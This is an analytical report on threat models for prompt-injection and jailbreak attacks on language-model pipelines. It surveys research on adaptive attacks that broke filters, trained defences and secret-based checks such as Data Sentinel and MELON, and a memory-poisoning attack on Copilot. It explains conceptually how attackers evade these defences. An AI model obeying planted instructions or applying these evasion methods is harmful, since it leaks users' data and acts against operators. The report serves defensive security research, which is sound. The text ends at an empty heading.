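# Attackers Who Try Again: Threat Models for Repeated and Insider Attacks on Language-Model Pipelines

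## Language-model pipelines and the parts of a threat model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment of a word at a time. Companies increasingly connect these models to mailboxes, file stores and other software, so a typed request can lead the model to send a message or change a file. A pipeline consists of the model, its instructions, the sources it reads, and its memory, tools, filters and logs.

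A threat model states what a pipeline's defenders assume an attacker knows and can change, see and attempt. These assumptions matter because a defence may hold against a stranger who sends one malicious e-mail but fail against one who sends a hundred and learns from the replies, or against a colleague who can edit the files the model reads.

### A request and the places where text enters

For example, a company's staff might share an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads e-mail and shared documents, keeps a memory between sessions, and can send messages and change files. Dana, who works in accounts, asks it to read this week's e-mails from suppliers, update the payment tracker and tell her team what is due.

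Before the model processes Dana's request, software places the system prompt and saved notes ahead of it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions written by the operator (in this company, the IT team), and the notes are ones the assistant saved to its memory in earlier sessions. The model then works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model may reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result, as text, to everything the model has read so far, and the loop starts again.

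In Dana's case, one call searches her mailbox and returns messages from suppliers, colleagues and anyone else who has her address. Another opens the payment tracker, which forty employees can edit. A third changes the tracker and returns a short confirmation or an error message, which is also text. The assistant may also save a note, for example that a supplier has changed banks, which then appears in the model's input before Dana's next request.

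Text therefore enters this pipeline at six places: the system prompt, the memory, Dana's request, the e-mails, the shared document and the messages that the tools return. Filters may scan the text on its way in or out. An external policy check, a rule in ordinary software that permits or refuses each action, may stand between the model and its tools. Logs record what happens.

Wang and colleagues sort the inputs by trust. Developers generally treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted. The databases a system retrieves documents from and the model's training data fall in between. The company assistant doesn't fit this scheme perfectly. A stranger's e-mail and the payment tracker both arrive as tool results, although very different people can write in them. The memory holds text that the model produced after reading both.

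### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the missing boundary

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, as when Dana coaxes the assistant into writing something prohibited. Prompt injection turns a model against the intent of its user or operator through instructions planted in text the model reads, as when a line in a supplier's e-mail causes the assistant to forward Dana's contracts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, whereas injections usually hurt particular users by leaking their data, changing their files or sending messages in their name.

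Injection can be direct or indirect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) defines the direct form as an attacker typing input that overrides the system's instructions. Dana would do this if she talked the assistant out of the IT team's rule against messaging people outside the company. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, e-mail or document and waits for the system to fetch them. The supplier in the example never touches the assistant. The categories overlap somewhat, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection.

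Injection is possible because of how a model receives its input. Hofer and colleagues describe how software flattens the whole exchange into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers showing where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins. Only these markers separate one kind of text from another. The model processes a sentence in a stranger's e-mail through the same mechanism as a sentence from the IT team.

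Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a customer's name. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never executes the field's contents as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no counterpart to this fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark which passages are data or train a model to prioritise instructions. David C treats such measures as ways to lower the odds of an attack, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to misuse its own.

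Better markers alone would not be enough, since the same words can be data in one task and an instruction in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out what the document requests. Dana's request combines the two, because she wants the assistant to act on what suppliers have written. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well on existing tests by suppressing outside text of this kind, but fail on tasks that depend on it.

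### The five parts of a threat model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on machine learning by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For attackers who can try again, it helps to divide capability into access, feedback and attempt budget. Together with goal and knowledge, these make up the five parts of the threat model.

An attacker's goal might be to change the bank details in Dana's tracker, obtain her contracts, or make the assistant useless. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks. In 30 of them the goal was to make a system do or report the wrong thing, in four it was to leak data, and in two it was to disrupt service. The goal also determines what counts as success. Hofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the unauthorised action has taken place in the simulated environment, which is a stricter test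 than whether the model agreed to it.

An attacker's knowledge includes both the pipeline's design and the details of a particular use. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full design. They compare an attacker who knows the exact user task with one who must write a single text that works across many tasks, and found that the less informed attacker did as well or better. Similarly, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that attacks its testers developed for a simulated office also worked in simulated banking, travel and team-chat settings. A company should probably not rely on outsiders not knowing what Dana will ask on a given morning.

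Access is what the attacker can touch. The most important kind is write access, the ability to change something the pipeline reads. An attacker can have little access and still know a lot. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for injections that stay close to the user's own task, lets its attacker insert text only at set places in an untrusted document, message or tool result. The attacker cannot delete or reorder existing text and has no permission to use the tools, so it can cause a harmful action only through the model. Yet the program that writes the attacks receives the user's request, an example of an acceptable outcome and the criteria for judging the result, which is more than most real email senders would have.

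Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from an attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three settings by access to the model:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- With black-box access with scores, the attacker can send any input and sees the numerical scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, but nothing of its interior.
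- With black-box access with outputs only, the attacker sees the finished text and no scores.

Nine of the 37 papers in the review by Wang and colleagues assume white-box access, and 28 assume black-box access. These terms describe access to the model, but a pipeline can reveal more or less than its model does. Wang and colleagues list logs, memory contents and the visible effects of actions as further channels. An outsider who mails Dana may learn only whether a payment arrived, and only weeks later. If the company's assistant runs on a model whose parameters are public, the same outsider can download the model and have white-box access to it while seeing almost nothing of the pipeline.

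It is still unsettled how much attackers gain by rehearsing on a copy of their target or on a similar model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks built with white-box access carried over to other models, some of them unrelated. Hofer and colleagues developed injections on two small open models and found that they did not carry over to GPT-5.

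The last part of the threat model is the attempt budget, the number of attempts an attacker can make before cost, time or exclusion stops them. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published jailbreak methods after giving them equal allowances of turns, retries, queries and sampled strategies. The ranking of the methods changed, and some lost much of their apparent advantage. An attack success rate therefore partly measures how long the attacker was able to search. This rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal, or the share of scenarios in which it does so within a stated number of attempts.

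### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

Papers on repeated attacks often use the word "multi-turn", with at least three different meanings across them. The meanings are easiest to tell apart by what carries over from one try to the next.

When an attacker escalates within one conversation, the history carries over from each message to the next. Zhang and colleagues write the model's reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *q*ₜ is the new message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is all earlier messages and replies. Each message may look harmless while the history moves the model towards a reply it would have refused to give at the start. Someone using Dana's account could begin with ordinary questions about payment rules and work gradually towards something the assistant should not disclose. Opening a new session removes the history, so the attacker has to start again unless the assistant has saved part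 of the exchange to its memory.

In repeated independent attempts, no attempt affects the next. A stranger sends Dana the same e-mail every Monday, and because LLMs choose their words partly at random, the fifth copy may succeed where four failed. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the attack must have succeeded easily on some tasks and kept failing on others.

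In optimisation, the attacker's knowledge carries over from one attempt to the next. The stranger reads the assistant's automatic reply and sends a reworded e-mail, and the pipeline may have no record linking the two e-mails. This is an iterated attack, in which earlier results guide later attempts. *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) also calls its attack "multi-turn", although the attack consists of separate sessions in which the target remembers nothing and only the attacker's program adjusts.

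CAISI's experiments show why it helps to distinguish optimisation from repetition. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, its staff developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. That gain came from fitting the attack to the model, whereas the rise from 57% to 80% came from repeating the same attacks.

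Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but the ambiguity remains. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that an attacker succeeds against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. On the same benchmark, the rate for the best model from any other developer was 16.5% within 15 attempts. "Within 15 attempts" could describe 15 copies of one text or 15 revisions by someone who is learning, and the two would mean quite different things for Dana's company. Anthropic reports tests of single-turn and multi-turn conversations with Opus 5 separately from tests of prompt injection.

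### Grades of access

Attackers of the company assistant can be ranked by what they are able to change. The lowest grade is a stranger who publishes text on a web page or e-mails Dana. Next is an ordinary user, who can talk to the assistant, then an employee, who can also edit shared documents, and then an operator, who can edit the system prompt or the memory. The highest is an administrator with root access, who controls the checks that enforce the rules and the logs that record activity, and can alter both. The last three grades have insider access, meaning access that the public lacks, and a thief with a stolen password has it too.

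In separate 2026 surveys, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven attacker models, and Zingg and colleagues describe four adversaries.

| Grade of access | Can write to | Usually sees | Nearest entry in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Nearest entry in Zingg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who publishes text | E-mails to staff, public web pages | Little beyond an occasional reply | External-content adversary | Inference-time adversary |
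| Ordinary user | Their own requests | Full replies | Black-box prompt user | Inference-time adversary |
| Employee who can edit shared documents | Documents that colleagues' requests draw on | Full replies, including replies about those documents | None that fits exactly | None |
| Operator | System prompt, memory | Prompts, settings, often logs | Insider or operator | None |
| Administrator of checks and logs (root) | Policy checks, filters, logs | Everything the pipeline records | Insider or operator | None |

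Of all the attackers, the employee gets the least attention in both surveys. Chang and colleagues show that an instruction that would be untrusted from an outside sender counts as trusted when it comes from inside the company, so defences that restrict only untrusted sources let it through. The employee also has an advantage in feedback, since someone who plants a line in the payment tracker can ask the assistant about the tracker, read the answer, and revise the line before Dana opens the file. Tests seldom cover attacks by employees. Chang and colleagues examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that AgentDojo, the framework that both CAISI and Hofer and colleagues used, does not specify whether the planted text comes from a trusted source.

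Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put insiders and operators in a single row, which covers privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings. They list audit logs and separation of duties among the relevant defences. An audit log is useful against an operator who rewrites the system prompt, because the change leaves a trace and a policy check can still refuse the resulting message. It is of little use against someone who can edit the log. Root access needs its own grade because it reaches the trusted base, the components whose integrity a defence needs to work.

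Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's table also has a separate row for an "adaptive query adversary", who submits many queries and uses the responses to improve them. This row covers two of the five parts, feedback and attempt budget, and an attacker with any grade of access might have plenty of both. They do say that one attacker can fit more than one of their models.

The insider that Zingg and colleagues describe works at the organisation that develops the model and tampers with its training data, code or parameters. Dana's colleagues work at a company that only uses the model, so they could not do this. Both surveys also include outsiders who poison training data or distribute altered copies of a model. Those attackers act before the company's pipeline exists, and the five grades leave them out.

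An attacker may not stay at one grade of access. Chang and colleagues describe an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot using an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused it to store a malicious instruction in its memory, which then influenced later conversations. The attacker who writes such a document needs only a stranger's access at first. Once the instruction is in memory, the attacker has changed something that otherwise only an operator could edit, and the pipeline may treat the instruction as trusted guidance the next time Dana asks about a payment.

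## The view that a defence must withstand the strongest attacker who knows it

Anyone defending Dana's assistant has to decide which attacker to plan for, and the strictest standard comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should need to stay secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they usually also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, though not enough to try every key.

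Nasr and colleagues apply both assumptions to LLMs. They consider a defence robust only if it withstands the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defence works, adapts the attack to it and faces no artificial limit on computation. Their study circulated in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

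### The precedent of image classifiers

The main evidence for this view used to come from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers regularly broke them, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite papers by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) and by Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) as part of this history. Athalye and colleagues studied defences that hid the gradients an attack would normally follow. Adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way.

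Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on LLMs have neglected this lesson. Many test a defence on a fixed collection of malicious prompts from earlier papers, while others run a general-purpose attack program with a small budget and don't adjust it to the defence. Good results on a fixed collection are especially weak evidence when the defence was trained on similar examples, because the defence may have learned to recognise only those.

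An algorithm that needs little computation could break most image defences better than any person could. Text attacks on language models are harder to optimise, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known gradient attack makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a string of just 20 tokens. Skilled people often do better by trial and error, so a convincing test of an LLM defence needs several kinds of attacker, including human ones.

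### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of a single loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how well they work against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next proposals. The loop takes four forms:

- In the gradient form, a program with access to the model's internals calculates which token replacements should help. Nasr and colleagues consider this form unreliable for LLMs and used it against only one defence.
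- In the reinforcement-learning form, a second LLM writes the attacks, and training adjusts its parameters towards texts that score well. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, which is about as literal an application of Kerckhoffs's principle as one could ask for.
- In the search form, an LLM rewrites earlier candidates without any further training. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a bare success or failure would give the search no way to tell which failed attempts came close.
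- In the human form, people write and revise the texts themselves. Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the system told them whether each attack had worked.

The human participants had less information about the defences than the programs did. The organisers hid the models' names and did not reveal that a defence might be in place.

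### Twelve defences and their results

The study covered 12 defences in four families. The first, prompting defences, changes the text around the model's input. Spotlighting marks where text has come from, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent jailbreaks. The second family trains models on examples of attacks, with Circuit Breakers covering jailbreaks and StruQ and MetaSecAlign covering injections. The third consists of filters, which are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. The fourth, made up of Data Sentinel and MELON, relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

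Most of these defences had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case the team tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Three of the four filters let through at least 90% of search attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

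These figures depend heavily on the underlying model. The table gives results for one fixed attack template and the search attack on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo framework. The last column shows how often the pipeline completed ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
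|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the fixed attack's success. The 1% figure comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, a model whose training had already brought the rate down to 5%. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed even without a defence, so a test using only that attack could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. Spotlighting and PIGuard did noticeably reduce the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome these combinations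 too, but they did not test this.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the 12 defences. The team followed each defence's original evaluation where it could, so "success" means different things. Against StruQ it meant making the model print a particular phrase, against Circuit Breakers it meant obtaining harmful content, and in AgentDojo it meant getting an agent to carry out an unauthorised task. The team also chose the form of attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence, and the forms used different feedback. For example, the search attack on filters used the filter's confidence score.

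Even the AgentDojo results are hard to compare. PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate in the Gemini columns, but the assistant it protected completed only 39% of ordinary tasks. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate text will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters' modest resistance would remain once they were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

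People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because it pools many participants' efforts but uses a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

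Most individual submissions failed, and against MELON no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. By the strongest-attacker standard these low rates are irrelevant, because an attacker needs only one text that works. The competition also shows that attackers can break a defence without being told about it, if they can closely observe the system's responses.

### Defences that depend on a secret

Kerckhoffs's principle permits a secret key but not a secret design. Data Sentinel has a kind of key, a hidden string that it gives to a separate model with instructions to repeat the string and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the string, the system treats the text as having hijacked the model and flags the text.

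The attack on Data Sentinel used reinforcement learning to produce text that changed how the main model interpreted its task but still let the detecting model repeat the string. The attack therefore didn't need to discover the string. The main model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model. The attack program's score reflected how likely the detecting model was to repeat the string, an advantage few outsiders would have.

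MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's real request and then with an instruction to summarise the tool outputs instead. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes the call to something in those outputs, since the second run didn't include the user's request. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this mechanism, because it happened to find texts that caused the harmful call only in the real run. Once the attacker had the paper and the implementation, it quickly found ways to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

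This comparison is the closest Nasr and colleagues come to measuring how much secrecy helps a defence. For this defence and this model, hiding the design protected about one scenario in five. The protection would probably not last, because a company cannot replace a design as easily as a key. Changing the wording of MELON's hidden instruction would do little against an attacker who knows about the second run with a different task.

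Researchers who accept the principle still disagree on how much the attacker should know. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials, which is close to Kerckhoffs's own position. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but not the model's weights, which the attacker also has under the strictest version of the principle.

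### An earlier result with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used that strictest version several months before Nasr and colleagues published. They tested eight defences, including filters, extra warnings, paraphrasing and additional training, on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defence.

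Every defence failed against more than half of the adapted attacks. The effect is clearest for the Llama agent, against which the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence. To get past a filter, the attack program optimised a string so that the agent would carry out the instruction and the filter would classify the text as harmless. One trained filter caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

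These results show that the defences could not withstand an attacker with full access to small models. They are much less informative about a company using a large model with private weights, especially as Hofer and colleagues later found that injections developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues' approach is more relevant to such a company, because their search attack and human participants needed no access to the model's internals.

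### Defences tested against adaptive attacks from the start

Some designers now test their own defences this way before publishing. He and colleagues did so with RETA, which trains a model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. The request is a more stable reference than the suspicious text, because the attacker can reword the text indefinitely but cannot change what Dana asked for.

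RETA's training also uses an attacking model, which earns one reward for succeeding and another for using strategies that earlier attacks do not cover. RETA includes the second reward because of a pilot experiment in which an attacker rewarded only for success settled on two templates. A model trained on that attacker's output became worse at resisting an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

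He and colleagues then ran six automated adaptive attacks against RETA on two small models. With RETA, the attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% with no defence. The hardest of the six, a genetic search based on Nasr and colleagues' settings, succeeded 57.5% of the time against the undefended Qwen model and 7.5% against RETA.

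That is a large improvement, but the test had only 40 cases for each model, so 7.5% is three successes. The attacks may also have been relatively weak. In the same tests, MetaSecAlign let through an average of only 12.5% of attacks on Qwen and 5% on Llama, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken a much larger version of it 96% of the time. Differences between the models could explain part of this gap, since a small model sometimes is not capable enough to complete the attacker's task. He and colleagues did not test human attackers. In some successful attacks, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

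Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94% of injections from a fixed collection and 87% of those from attackers built to defeat it, a much smaller drop than in most of the 2025 results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it held. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

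### A standard that moves with the attackers

The strongest available attacker also changes over time. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed injections had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The team built a stronger attacker to find out whether these failures meant the problem was solved.

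Kurakin and colleagues used an attacker made up of 16 LLM agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The team chose mostly harmless calls so that a model could not pass merely by recognising that an action was dangerous.

Attacking agents powered by Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. They succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Within the first 150 attempts, the Argon-powered attacker broke 13% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon, while attackers powered by three earlier Gemini models broke none. A team that had only those earlier models to test with would therefore have seen no successful attacks in that many attempts.

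The 34% figure does not estimate how often someone could steal Dana's contracts, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model, and a model may log a stranger's blood pressure more readily than it would send out confidential files. In a separate test with those protections on, a version of their attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. In 2025, the search attack had broken nearly half of the same 80 scenarios within 22 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different. It suggests that defences have improved considerably, though none of the models Kurakin and colleagues tested was fully robust.

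These results also show that the strongest-attacker standard can help people choose between models, even if every model fails it. The difference between 34% and 99% would be useful to a company choosing a model for its assistant.

### What failure under this standard shows

A more serious objection is that a defence might fail against an attacker with unlimited computation and still stop everyone who tries to attack Dana's company. Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether defences are effective, and that how hard each one is to break is a separate question. They accept that a defence can legitimately depend on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than current technology can provide. They don't think a defence deserves the same confidence if an ordinary cluster of GPUs, the processors used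 to run AI models, can break it in 24 hours.

This is a good reply as far as computation is concerned, because the experiments used far from unlimited resources. The search attack made at most 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and many criminals have the resources to do that.

The reply is weaker on feedback and access. The attackers in the study could see how the agent responded, and nobody blocked them after repeated failures. A stranger who e-mails Dana has neither advantage, though they could practise against a copy of any publicly available filter. The results apply more directly to an employee who can edit shared documents.

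Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". In their own tests, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to 46. A test that measures only whether a defence can be broken doesn't measure that extra effort. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, and a company might reasonably decide that the protection wasn't worth the loss.

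A defence that fails a test may therefore still be useful, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone where one successful attack would do serious harm and the attacker can observe the results. Passing a test doesn't prove that a defence is secure either because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, experiments can only show that particular attacks failed. RETA's results therefore remain provisional until independent attackers, including people, have tried to break it.

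The evidence also leaves out an important class of defences, because neither Nasr and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues explain that in most of their scenarios an injection against such a system would be certain to fail, because the system reads the planted text only after making its plan. They add that these systems suit only some tasks. Dana's request to act on what her suppliers have written could be difficult for one, because some of the actions needed depend on what is in the e-mails.

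## The view that real attackers are limited by cost and skill

Dana's company could also judge a defence against the people likely to attack it. Few of them have a cluster of GPUs or will read the paper that describes the defence. Most want money, take the easiest route to it, and stop when an attack costs more than it earns. By this standard, a defence that stops these people is worth having even if a better-equipped attacker could break it.

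### Attackers who take the easiest route

Research on image classifiers is the main precedent for the strongest-attacker standard, but it also produced an early argument for modelling attackers realistically. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed papers on defences against slightly altered pictures. In nearly all of these papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen picture and could change it only a little. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack under these rules and couldn't find a convincing one.

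The papers' most common example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software, whereas anyone could reliably knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers who claim to improve security should describe a realistic attacker, ideally one based on attacks against a real system.

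A realistic attacker isn't always weaker than the one a test assumes. Gilmer and colleagues examined a leading defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken the defence under the usual rules. It failed completely when the attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the program after a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model. A test that assumes a sophisticated attacker can therefore miss the first thing an unskilled attacker would try, if the test's rules forbid it.

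Defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended classifier made more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an undefended one, so the defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation counts all errors equally, which would be wrong for Dana's assistant, because a diverted payment is far worse than a summary she has to write herself. But it accounts for how often attacks occur, which the strongest-attacker standard leaves out.

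In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then studied some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old evasion techniques.

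The phishing sample includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss any page that an attacker had optimised well enough for the detector to pass confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about this. When they ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". More recently, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network-intrusion detector.

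For language models, attackers' lack of gradients is only mildly reassuring, because the people and search programs that broke defences in Nasr and colleagues' study didn't need them. The skill and effort an attack takes matter more, but researchers seldom measure them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

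A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector shows why labour matters. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners also submitted last, so their lower query count may have taken more time to achieve. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) make the related complaint that tests of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks commonly measure peak ability under generous computing budgets.

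### What developers say they are trying to stop

Anthropic has said that some of its safeguards are not meant to stop every attacker. In May 2025, it introduced Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These include Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic stated that the protections did not aim to prevent non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts.

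A universal jailbreak gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the filters, measures success accordingly. Under its grading instructions, answers are judged by whether they cover a minimum number of topics on a checklist, so an attacker who obtains one isolated fact would not normally count as successful. In a later safeguards report, Anthropic calls highly effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning technique.

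An earlier version of Anthropic's policy indicates which attackers these protections are meant to stop. It set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Someone with that background would presumably need help with many steps, which may be why the safeguards concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

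Anthropic designed the accompanying security measures to protect the model's parameters from theft by attackers who do not work for a state. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic then narrowed it to exclude insiders who meet either condition.

These statements describe the attacker's skill and aims, but not how many attempts they can make. They are also hard to compare with other developers' claims. Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, and acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity.

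*How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several automated attacks that Google uses to test its systems, each of which repeatedly revises an injection. One adds random tokens and keeps them only if they raise the probability of success, while another uses only the text the model produces. Gavish (2026) adds in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

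### Prompt injections on the public web

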